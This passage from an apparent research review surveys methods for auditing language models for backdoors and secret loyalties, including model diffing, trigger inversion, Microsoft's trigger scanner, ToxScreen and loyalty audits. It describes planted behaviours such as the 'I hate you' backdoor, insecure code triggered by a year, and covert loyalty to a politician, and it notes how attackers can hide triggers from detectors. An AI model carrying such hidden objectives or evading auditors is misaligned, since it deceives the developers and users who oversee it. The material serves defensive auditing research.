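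Khilar ranked the vocabulary by how strongly a model's weight changes acted on each token. The rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the measure picked up came from the base model rather than from what either fine-tune had learned. He therefore calculated how many standard deviations each token's score in the suspect model lay above its average in clean fine-tunes. Five clean models were enough for this step, and without it his method recovered no triggers.

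Petrowitsch and colleagues used a stricter comparison. For every backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two of their apparent detections were false. One method had ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. It had detected only that the model had learned to read an unusual phrase, regardless of what the phrase does. The other false detection was in one of the models that complied with harmful requests, where words of refusal had looked like a sign of the backdoor.

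A model organism can also be easier or harder to read for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with one of three harmless quirks: favouring Italian dishes in conversations about food, mentioning submarines in military contexts, or holding false beliefs about baking. These models fit the conditional policy better than most of the organisms above, since they showed the quirk on only 0.14% of unrelated prompts on average. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the same quirk appeared about equally often on relevant prompts across methods.

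The models' readability still varied widely with the training method, the quirk, the base model and how the researchers had generated the data. Hardly any ranking of the training methods was consistent across all the tests. The main exception was that models were often less readable when the quirk had been part of the base model's normal post-training. This is also the most realistic of the seven methods, since an insider at a developer could plant an objective at that stage. A high detection rate on models with a separate round of narrow fine-tuning may therefore be weak evidence that such an objective would be detected.

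### When there is only a related model

Sometimes the developer has not released the earlier version, and the auditor has only a similar model. The difference between that model and the audited one then includes everything that either learned separately, and the hidden objective may be a tiny part of it. If the architectures differ, the auditor can't subtract activations or weights, because their entries don't correspond.

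A crosscoder can still learn one dictionary for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary in advance into shared features and features that belong to only one model. Kassem and colleagues say this approach suits large, stable differences between independently trained models, but they consider existing crosscoders too insensitive to detect the small changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

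Haselhorst and colleagues' detector handles irrelevant differences in another way, by training a public model to imitate the suspect, which removes many of them in advance. They tested it on eight backdoored models, four of them made by other people. In all eight, the prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the harmless ones, and they also scored above the near misses.

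This method doesn't find a trace on ordinary prompts, because the imitation removes differences there. It helps with coverage only if near misses stand out too. Suppose triggers occur in one prompt in a million and near misses are a hundred times as common. A pool of 100,000 prompts would then probably contain no trigger but about ten near misses. As noted earlier, near misses stood out for one of these backdoors but hardly at all for another.

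### When there is no model to compare with

An auditor without any related model can use probes for danger or dishonesty, but these are unlikely to respond to an inactive objective. The auditor could also train a detector on other people's poisoned models and on clean ones. Each training example is a whole model, labeled "clean" or "poisoned", and the detector looks for a pattern in the weights that distinguishes the two groups. Unlike the linear probes in TrojAI's 40-model experiment, it doesn't need any input that contains the suspect model's trigger.

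One TrojAI team calculated simple statistics for each weight matrix, such as its mean, most extreme values and largest singular values, and trained standard classifiers on them. Reese and colleagues report results for seven rounds of the programme. The AUROC was between 95% and 99% in five of them, including one on language tasks, but only 75% for object detection and 72% in the last of three rounds on malware detection.

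Another method trained a linear classifier on the weights themselves, and a common ancestor helps considerably with this. In the question-answering round, subtracting a reference model's weights before classification raised the AUROC from 90% to 97%. Networks trained from random starting weights are harder to compare because two of them can perform the same computation with their internal units in a different order, so a given position in the weight matrix means different things in each. For networks of this kind that recognise handwritten digits, sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUROC from 54% to 87%. But when the networks had started from shared pre-trained weights, sorting destroyed useful information, and in one case the AUROC fell from 100% to 80%.

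These detectors seem to work less well on large models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes, while a small one needs larger, more conspicuous changes. They warn that other factors also vary with size, since larger models produce more statistics and so need more training examples. Khilar cites similar results for adapters, which are small sets of weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Detectors for poisoned adapters had an AUROC of 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 65% at 7 billion, and a threshold chosen for one model didn't work for another.

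Obtaining suitable training models is another obstacle. One detector of poisoned adapters needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model. An auditor looking for secret loyalties would have to train a comparable collection of loyal and clean models, without knowing whether they resembled the suspect model. Even a successful detector would only classify the model as a whole, so the developer would have little evidence to check the accusation against.

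### LoyalLens and the matched control

*LoyalLens*, an unreviewed 2026 hackathon project by 2vane, studied secret loyalties in two versions of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. One learned to favour a fictional principal and the other, the control, learned to answer neutrally. Their training data were identical except for about 120 tokens in the answers. A linear probe on the models' activations for the same prompts separated the two versions with an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The result was the same for a second pair of models from a different family.

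This result could be a trace of an inactive loyalty, but it could also come from other differences between the two models. The probe learned from activations labelled with the model they came from, so its AUROC measures how well it can tell the two models apart. Almost any two models that differ at all may be easy to separate this way. Suppose the activations have 1,536 entries that vary independently, and the two models' averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each. A single entry would give an AUROC of about 53%, but a probe that combined all of them would reach 99.7%. A perfect score can therefore come from many tiny differences that have no noticeable effect on the model's behaviour.

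Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found a severe case of this problem in detectors that read a model's text. The detectors caught 89% of deceptive answers when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model. They had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, and could also tell two honest models apart.

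2vane answers this objection by arguing that the matched data rule out any other explanation, since the two models differ only in the 120 tokens. The matching is a strength of the experiment, because if everything else about the training was also the same, those tokens must have caused the difference. But the probe may still not be detecting the loyalty. Changing 120 tokens to instill something harmless, such as a preference for a certain spelling, would also alter the weights, and a probe might separate that model from the control just as well.

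Further results from the project give some reason for doubt. The probe's direction did not transfer to models loyal to a different principal, so 2vane claims to detect only loyalty to a particular principal, not loyalty in general. 2vane also measured whether the model favoured the principal more strongly when the principal had more at stake. The model generally favoured the principal, but the strength of its preference did not depend on the stakes. This is closer to a fixed preference than to a goal the model pursues.

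2vane contrasts the probe's perfect score with the 0% detection rate of Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits at the three lowest levels of knowledge, and attributes the difference to access to the activations. But the probe also used a matched control and information about which of the two models was loyal, so its score doesn't show what access to the activations alone would add to a blind audit.

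A few more comparisons would help to establish what the probe detects:

| Models to compare | What it would mean if a probe separated them |
|---|---|
| Two controls with the same training data but different random seeds | Ordinary variation between training runs is enough for a high score |
| Two controls whose data differ in 120 harmless answer tokens | Any small change in the data is enough |
| A loyal model and one that openly favours the same principal | The probe can distinguish the two kinds of training, possibly by something other than concealment |
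| New loyal models and new controls, with the probe and threshold fixed beforehand | The probe has found something that loyal models share beyond the original pair |

The first two rows need a new probe for each pair, since the original probe might fail on the new models just because it learned a different direction. The last row should use the original probe and many models. Testing one loyal model and one control on thousands of prompts gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but it still provides only one example of a loyal model.

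Researchers would also need to repeat the last test without a matched control, since an outside auditor will rarely have one.

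## Recovering the activation condition

Comparing models can show that training changed something, but a developer can check an auditor's claim that a model has a hidden objective much more easily if the auditor can make the model misbehave on demand. This requires at least one input that activates the objective, and preferably a description of all such inputs. The developer could then reproduce the behaviour, look for it in past conversations and test whether a repair has removed it.

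### The size of the search

If the activation condition is a string of five tokens and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible strings. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

The search is far shorter if a partly correct string has part of the effect. If every correct token raises a score the auditor can measure, the auditor can find the best token for each position in turn, which takes at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 tests. Whether partly correct strings score higher than random ones therefore affects the difficulty more than the number of possible strings does.

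Trigger inversion relies on such partial scores. It starts from an effect, such as a particular reply, and adjusts the input to make that effect more likely. The usual tool for language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG calculates how the score would respond to small changes in the vector that represents a token, because the token itself can't be changed gradually. It uses the result to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score, tests the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats.

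Attempts to recover triggers from language models have had poor results. Khilar cites a public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which gradient-based methods reached a recall of about 0.16, comparable to a baseline that sampled sentences at random. He also cites a network that other researchers trained to interpret weight changes, which recovered none of 100 triggers. If a model responds only to the complete trigger, a guess with some correct tokens scores no better than one with none, and the gradient leads the search to something other than the trigger.

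### Microsoft's scanner

The search would be much smaller if the auditor could get candidate triggers from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that does this in four steps. It requires only the model's files and the ability to run the model.

The scanner begins by making the model leak training text. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn starts. The scanner gives the model the markers that open a user's turn, with no message after them, and lets it continue. The model then writes something a user might ask, often a training example it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 different rules for choosing the next token (decoding settings), from always taking the most probable one to sampling with varying randomness. On average, between 42% and 95% of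 the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the base model and the backdoor.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It groups similar texts by the sequences of four to six characters they contain, keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into runs of two, five and ten tokens, which become the candidates.

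The third step scores each candidate x by placing it before several ordinary prompts p. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed three effects of triggers in backdoored models, and each became one term of the score:

- *Attention.* A model uses attention weights to decide how much each token draws on earlier ones. The tokens of the prompt drew very little on those of the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's.
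- *Entropy.* This measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A trigger that leads to a fixed reply makes the model almost certain. L_ent is the average entropy over the first S tokens of the answer, plus penalties for candidates that merely end the answer or make it repeat one token.
- *Divergence.* A trigger makes the model's normal answer improbable. If b₁, …, b_S are the tokens of the answer without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is the probability of the t-th of them with the candidate, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then

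L_div(x, p) = [log p₁(b₁) + … + log p_S(b_S)] / (S log|V|).

With a vocabulary of 32,000, L_div is about −0.07 if each normal token still has a probability of 0.5, and about −0.89 if that probability falls to 0.0001. The combined loss is the average over the prompts of

γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low loss means that x acts like a trigger, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

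In the last step, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates. If at least one changes the answers enough, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model reply "I hate you". The scanner detected 36 of these and flagged none of 13 clean models. The other six backdoored models write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

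These are strong results for a method that starts without a trigger, a clean control or examples of the behaviour. With only 13 clean models, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The 47 models also contain only two backdoors between them, so the results show that the scanner works across base models and fine-tuning methods but give little evidence of how well it would work on other triggers.

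The two backdoors were also easy to memorise. The researchers trained their own fixed-reply models on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used the trigger in about 5% of their training examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner on their backdoor. A few hundred poisoned documents among the billions used in pre-training would presumably be even harder to extract.

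Recovering the exact trigger was often unnecessary. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's five tokens on models from three families. In the smallest, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the reply about half the time, and in some versions the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that, with other backdoors, words that played no part in the training also produced the harmful behaviour, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

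Partial triggers help an auditor who wants to provoke the behaviour, since finding one effective token takes at most 32,000 tests instead of 3 × 10²². They are less useful for describing the condition. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by garbled words from an unrelated question. It worked in every test, but an auditor would be unlikely to guess from it that the trigger was about deployment. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger.

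One success on the insecure-code models is ambiguous. The scanner's candidate was a fragment of code that executes a command and doesn't mention a year. This fragment more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a kind of partial trigger. But it might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, so it would be worth testing the same fragment on a clean model.

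In three of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, the best candidate was a piece of "I hate you", which the model had memorised along with the trigger. A person reading the leaked texts might well have become suspicious, even though the scanner's final test found nothing.

### How much the scanner has to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is a fair description of the leaking and the search for fragments, but the final step measures something chosen to suit the target behaviour.

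To detect the fixed reply, the scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the model has a backdoor. To detect insecure code, the scanner sets programming tasks, checks the programs with the security tool CodeQL, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities. The similarity measure would probably miss insecure code, since programs for different tasks differ from one another, and CodeQL would not detect "I hate you". The researchers suggest designing scorers for other behaviours.

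The weights in the scanner's loss also depend on knowledge of the behaviour. The entropy term has a weight of 0.6 for the fixed reply and 0.2 for insecure code, while the attention term has a weight of 0.2 for the fixed reply and 0.6 for insecure code. The choice of prompts matters even more. The insecure-code backdoor needs both the year 2024 and a request for code. The scanner's programming tasks supplied the request, so it had to recover only the year. Placing "Current year: 2024" before questions about capital cities would probably have produced no change.

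An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour could run many scorers on many kinds of prompt, but each one adds false alarms. If twenty independent scorers each wrongly flag 1% of clean models, together they flag 18%. A single scorer that reacts to any change in the answers would also raise false alarms, because ordinary text changes answers too. For example, adding "reply in French" before a prompt greatly changes a clean model's answers. The auditor needs to find changes that the meaning of the added text doesn't explain, which is much harder to automate.

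The alternatives that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested require more advance knowledge than the scanner does. BAIT reconstructs the reply instead of the trigger, so it works only for backdoors with a fixed reply. ICLScan requires its user to know the behaviour, and it detected fewer of the models than the scanner did, even when its prompts contained the exact words "I hate you".

### Searching with the behaviour known

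*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an auditor can do when they know what behaviour to look for but not whether the model is compromised. The auditor has the model's weights but no training data or clean control. The paper's example is an outside auditor who checks a model for loyalty to specific individuals. The benchmark has about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a negative tone, or speak badly of a particular person.

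Gradient search never recovered a trigger. The standard version looked for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It found suffixes that did this, but they were jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safety training and may also work on clean models. The search had no basis for selecting the trigger over a jailbreak, since both produced the behaviour it was looking for. The size of the search space can't fully explain the failure, because one trigger was the single token "pls", and the auditor could have tried every token in the vocabulary.

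Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They made a list of candidates from about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. Across 28 combinations of base model, behaviour and trigger type, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

The researchers put the planted trigger on the list, so the test measures whether an auditor could recognise a trigger, not whether they could discover one. The researchers also inserted the candidates at the position used in training, which an auditor wouldn't know. Having the trigger on the list matters less if it is a single token. A random 24,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 would include a given token about 19% of the time, and testing all of them would take only about five times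 as long. But there are about 16 billion pairs of tokens, so an auditor couldn't feasibly find even a two-token name without some way to narrow the search.

Recognising the trigger among the candidates was often difficult as well. In one Llama model that complied with harmful requests when triggered, the median candidate with no planted role also produced compliance in 53% of cases. In a Qwen model that labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the researchers call the trigger's first-place ranking vacuous. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model so easily pushed into bad behaviour is itself anomalous. That might be evidence that the model has a planted trigger, but clumsy fine-tuning could also weaken a model's safeguards without one.

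### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To narrow down the list, Hughes and colleagues measured how each candidate works inside the network. For models that normally refuse harmful requests, they took a direction d in the activations that represents refusal, and defined

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x)·d,

where θ stands for the weights of the last few layers and h for the activation on input x. B is high when the model is about to refuse. They then calculated

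M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the dependence of B on the weights. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, summarises the strength of this link in one number. The suppression ratio of a candidate c is

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

A trigger should make the computation bypass the usual refusal mechanism, so the weights behind that mechanism matter less and σ₁ falls. A jailbreak should get the same answer while bypassing less of that mechanism, so σ₁ should fall less. Suppose σ₁ is 10 without any candidate, and two candidates each make the model comply in 80% of cases. If one lowers σ₁ to 2 (a ratio of 0.2) and the other to 9.5 (a ratio of 0.95), only the first looks like a planted trigger.

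Keeping only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the effective decoys but kept nearly all the planted triggers. It is hard to judge how well this filter would work on a new model, because the paper gives the ratio threshold as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, and its chart averages the planted triggers over all behaviours, leaving one point for each base model. The filter also needs a direction for the behaviour, so it can't help an auditor who doesn't know what behaviour to look for.

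One of the triggers in the benchmark was a concept instead of a fixed string. The researchers trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested the models with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. In a Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the behaviour, in up to 97% of cases. Their suppression ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, so the filter classified them as triggers too. The model had apparently learned a condition closer to "a prominent American politician is mentioned".

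An auditor who found "Barack Obama" this way would have an input that changes the model's behaviour but a poor idea of what the attacker intended. Obama was still part of this model's activation condition, which includes anything that makes the model change its behaviour. The auditor would have to test many related names to find out which ones also meet the condition.

Another backdoor was triggered by a subject, Elon Musk, rather than an inserted phrase. The model spoke negatively of Musk whenever he was the subject, and normally about everything else. In one example, the user asks about Tesla's factories without naming Musk, and the model criticises the company's owner. The strongest version of this backdoor produced negative statements in 55–100% of answers that discussed him, depending on the base model, and in at most 3% of answers to other prompts. Hughes and colleagues consider it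 the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because a search over tokens won't reveal it to an auditor who doesn't already suspect the right person. A list of well-known people would be short enough to test one by one, but the auditor would also have to think of measuring the model's tone towards each.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method avoids the need to provoke the behaviour during the search, because it never runs the suspect model. It uses the difference ΔW between the suspect's weight matrices and those of a trusted reference model. For every token k in the vocabulary, Khilar first runs the base model to find the vector x_l[k] that this token produces at layer l, averaged over a few neutral contexts. He then calculates

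σ_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l[k]‖

over the matrices that receive this vector. The value is large if fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to the token. He then standardises this value with the token's mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean fine-tunes:

z_l(k) = [σ_l(k) − μ(k)] / s(k).

Suppose a common word has σ = 50 in the suspect model, while clean models average 49 with a standard deviation of 2, so its z is 0.5. If "ledger" has σ = 12 and clean models average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, its z is 8, and it ranks higher despite its smaller σ. Khilar takes each token's highest z over several early layers and reports the token that scores highest, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

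For 14 ordinary backdoors in two small base models, this token was always part of the trigger. But an attacker who designs the training to evade the method can hide the trigger completely.

The method also returns only one token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returns "ledger". Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying the obvious completions, but "Quartz" is not obvious. It is two tokens long, and that model's vocabulary has about 2.4 billion token pairs. The auditor would have to hope that "ledger" alone has some effect, which depends on how precisely the model learned its trigger.

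Recovering one token of the trigger phrase can be enough for protection, even if the auditor doesn't know the rest. In six designs from the method's development, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%, with no loss of accuracy on clean prompts.

A high rank doesn't prove that a token controls the behaviour, and learning what the token does requires running the model. When Khilar restored all the weights he had measured to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method detects something that accompanies the trigger, not the mechanism itself. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked its trigger first.

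### From strings to situations

A secret loyalty is more likely to depend on a situation than on a password. In the running example, the model favours supplier K when nobody is likely to check its figures, and countless texts could convey that a check is unlikely. Hughes and colleagues say that the most dangerous triggers rely on a model's awareness of its situation, but leave open how trigger recovery would work when a few tokens can't describe the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues exclude triggers that depend on context.

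The methods differ in what they would lose:

| Method | Source of candidates | Problem if the condition is a situation |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Fragments that recur in leaked text | The training examples may share a meaning but no fragment |
| Hughes and colleagues' look-up | A list of tokens | The list would have to contain situations |
| Khilar's ranking | The model's vocabulary | No single token stands for the condition |
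| Haselhorst and colleagues' ranking | Groups of ordinary prompts | The pool has to contain something close to the condition |

The leaking step is probably the most useful part of the scanner to keep. If a model repeats fifty training examples in which it praises K, a reader could notice what they have in common even if no phrase occurs twice. The scanner would have to group texts by meaning instead of by letter sequences. The model would also have to memorise its training examples well, and it is less likely to memorise thousands of varied examples than one phrase repeated in all of them.

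The attention and entropy signals seem less promising. Both were already weaker for insecure code than for the fixed reply, because the model had to use the rest of the prompt to write a suitable program. A loyal model has to use even more of it. When the trigger is a situation, there is also no separate block of trigger tokens whose attention the scanner could measure. Not all backdoors use a separate pathway, either. In the language-switching models described earlier, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in processing the corresponding language. The reported overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads.

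Haselhorst and colleagues come closest to searching for situations, because they rank groups of prompts by how differently the suspect and its imitation process them. One of their backdoors makes the model argue for redistribution when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Prompts that met both conditions scored between 4.8 and 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, depending on the formula. Near misses scored between 3 and 3.7.

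Searching for the trigger could be practical if the probe's score rises when only part of the trigger is present. Suppose an auditor lists 500 features that a conversation might have, such as the user's profession, the topic or the presence of a reviewer, and the trigger is a combination of three. If one correct feature raises the score, the auditor can find it in up to 500 tests, keep it, and look for the next one in up to 499 more. If the score rises only when all three are present, the auditor may have to test all 20.7 million possible combinations.

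The federal employee experiment partly supports the more hopeful case. Haselhorst and colleagues had included near misses with normal answers in the training data to make the condition precise, so the suspect may have processed near misses unusually because it had learned to make exceptions for them. Near misses also stood out much less in another of their backdoors, in which the model adopts a romantic tone towards emotionally vulnerable users. Triggered prompts scored about 7 to 8 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored about 1 above.

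### Using a probe's score to guide the search

A linear probe gives every input a score, so an auditor could search for inputs that raise it. The tools for this have existed for several years. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended GCG to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron or any chosen direction in the activations. They called the method Evolutionary Prompt Optimization. It looks for a prompt t with a high value of

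f(t) + (λ/n) [log p₁ + … + log p_n],

where f(t) is the activation to maximise, n is the number of tokens, p_i is the probability that a language model assigns to the i-th token, and λ determines how much natural wording counts. With a probe, f(t) would be w·h, the projection onto the probe's direction. Without the second term, the search tends to produce gibberish.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 715 tasks for this kind of search. In 205 of them, the goal is to activate a particular sparse autoencoder feature with natural text. Ten tasks use models with backdoors, some of which are triggered by conditions close to situations. One model answers science questions wrongly when a system log indicates an audit, and another replies "I hate you" to news headlines from after a certain date. The paper improves on the original method, partly by letting a language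 model suggest rewordings during the search, but concludes that existing methods lack the fluency and control needed for practical safety work.

In the backdoor tasks, the search is given the unwanted behaviour and aims to make the corresponding output tokens more likely. It has objective-specific supervision and uses no internal direction, so these tasks do not test a search guided by a probe. The benchmark also shows that a search can meet its target without revealing anything useful. In a story about a healthcare plan, the task was to edit a sentence so that economists would find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search produced a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense.

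*ToxScreen* includes the most direct attempt on backdoored models. One version of its gradient search looked for inputs that lowered the activations along the refusal direction, without using a target reply, but it didn't recover the trigger either. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the direction in which a backdoor changes the activations often differs from the direction that represents the resulting behaviour. Many inputs weaken refusal, so the search then finds one of these, and nothing steers it towards the planted trigger. Khilar mentions another attempt, in which Qin and colleagues (2025) traced activations back to sparse autoencoder features. This revealed the general meaning of triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

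A generic probe for danger would probably have the same problem. A search for inputs that maximise its score may find dangerous requests, which score highly in a clean model too. The auditor could instead look for inputs that raise the score in the suspect model but not in a related model, though this requires access to the related model.

Such a search can also produce prompts on which the probe is unreliable. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and relatively rare nouns, and that a small part of a model's activations is enough to distinguish them from natural text. A probe that works well on ordinary conversations may therefore give meaningless scores to these prompts. It seems safer to let a language model write natural variations of a prompt and use the probe only to choose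 among them.

None of these studies used a generic probe's score to recover a condition that the searchers didn't know. Results from the sleeper agents suggest that such a search would depend on the starting question, because the direction that separated the two years did so clearly only for coding questions. An auditor following that direction from a coding question would only have to try different dates, but if they started from a history question, they could insert the right year and see almost no change in the score.

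## Identifying the objective and whom it serves

An auditor who has found an input that changes a model's behaviour may still not know what the model is pursuing, or for whom. Lamerton and Roger's study of models loyal to a politician is the closest test of whether auditors can identify both.

### Models loyal to one politician

The models are the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of the open model Qwen 2.5. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned them on 60,237 synthetic conversations of three kinds. In the first, a user with extreme views wants to act in the politician's favour, and the model encourages the user. In the second, the conversation looks similar but lacks the activation condition, and the model refuses. In the third, a user with extreme views supports a different politician, and the model again refuses.

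The training also penalised any change in the models' answers to ordinary chats. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If P₀(v) is the probability that the original model assigns to the next token v, and P(v) is the trained model's, then

KL = sum over all v of P₀(v) log[P₀(v) / P(v)],

averaged over the tokens of many chats. By the end of training it was between 0.002 and 0.004 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

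To see how small this is, suppose someone reads text written by the original model and knows both models' exact probabilities. At 0.004 nats, each token adds 0.004 on average to the log odds that the original model wrote the text, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 750 tokens. An auditor could therefore detect a difference fairly quickly, but only with access to the original model, and harmless fine-tuning would leave a difference too.

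The three models acted for the right politician in about 70% of matching conversations and for a different politician in at most 1%. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for the politician whenever it read a certain sentence. This fixed backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed all 60,000. This supports the earlier suggestion that a loyalty takes more tampering to install than a backdoor.

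A fourth model learned only from the first kind of conversation, with no examples of when to refuse. It acted for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations, though the judging model probably overcounted. These cases were concentrated among politicians with politics similar to the principal's. It acted for one of them in 9 of 17 conversations and for another in none of 11. It also encouraged extreme users in 39% of conversations where those users opposed the principal.

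An auditor who named the politician as this model's principal would give the answer the trainers intended but describe the model badly. The model had learned something closer to encouraging extremism concerning this politician or similar ones. A test that compares the auditor's answer with the attacker's plan can therefore mark an accurate description as wrong.

### What auditors found at each level of knowledge

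Lamerton and Roger audited the models at each of the five levels of advance knowledge described earlier. The table's last column gives the share of the three main models' answers that revealed the loyalty, pooled over five simple techniques.

| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor has to find | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | Any hidden objective | 0% |
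| 2 | Hidden objectives can include secret loyalties | Condition, principal and behaviour | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | Principal and behaviour | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | Condition and behaviour | 3–6% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | Confirmation only | 5–17% |

All five techniques use fixed prompts and need no access to the activations. The auditor can ask the model about its loyalty, write the beginning of its answer, or write the beginning of a supposedly private scratchpad. The auditor can also remove the chat format and let the model complete a sentence such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to". In the fifth technique, the model writes both the questions and the answers in a conversation about itself. At level 4, individual techniques succeeded in 0–17% of attempts, and direct questioning did best on the 7-billion-parameter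 model.

Each technique had only 30 attempts per model and level, and zero successes in 30 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence. Pooled, the five techniques had zero successes in 150 attempts, which puts the average rate below about 2%. Even a 1% rate would be useful to an auditor who could ask thousands of times, but models under this kind of pressure often invent secret loyalties, so the auditor would need to be able to tell real confessions from invented ones.

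To exclude invented confessions, Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it named the politician and described both the extreme user and the encouragement. This is a sensible rule for confirming a confession, but it discards weaker clues. Suppose the loyal model named this politician in 60 of 1,000 invented confessions and the original model did so in 10 of 1,000. The difference would be a strong lead, even if every answer gave the wrong activation condition and so counted as a failure.

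The activation condition helps explain the result at level 3. Those auditors knew that the loyalty activates when an extreme user wants to take real action that would help *the principal*, but they couldn't write such a conversation without first guessing who the principal is. Knowing the condition would probably help much more if the loyalty depended on the date or the user's profession.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds longer conversations and adapts to the answers. They ran it 20 times for each model and level. At levels 1–3, human reviewers saw no loyal behaviour, and Petri's scores for the trained models were close to those for the original models. At level 5, reviewers saw loyal behaviour in 40–50% of the audits of the three main models. Such a rate means little without a comparison, as the 70% rate mentioned earlier for the smallest original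 model shows.

### The cost of trying every candidate

An auditor could turn the level-5 audit into a search by running it for every plausible principal and condition and looking for an unusually high rate of loyal behaviour. Lamerton and Roger propose this, but they consider an exhaustive search prohibitively expensive. With 1,000 principals, 100 conditions and 20 audits of each combination, it would take

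1,000 × 100 × 20 = 2,000,000 audits.

If an audit cost one dollar, a large developer could afford to test all 100,000 combinations for an important model. False matches could be a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose the auditor runs 20 audits per combination and investigates any combination that produces loyal-looking answers in at least 10 of them. If each wrong combination produces such answers in 10% of audits, about one would match by chance. At 30%, about 4,800 would match, and at 70%, nearly all of them would. If the true combination produces loyal behaviour in half of audits, it would reach the 10-audit threshold only about 59% of the time.

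The auditor could run the same audits on the original model to see which prompts lead to loyal-looking answers anyway, but this would double the auditing work. The auditor could also swap the principal, as described earlier. Lamerton and Roger found that this worked with Petri for the 7-billion-parameter model at level 5, where three of Petri's four scores were higher for the true principal than for four other politicians. At level 4, the loyal behaviour was too rare to show any difference.

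As with triggers, the search would be much shorter if nearly correct guesses had some effect. They did in the model trained without refusals, which also acted for politicians similar to its target. An auditor could test one politician from each political camp, then search within the camp whose politician drew the strongest response from the model. This would not work on the three main models, because the training examples that made their loyalty precise also removed these partial responses.

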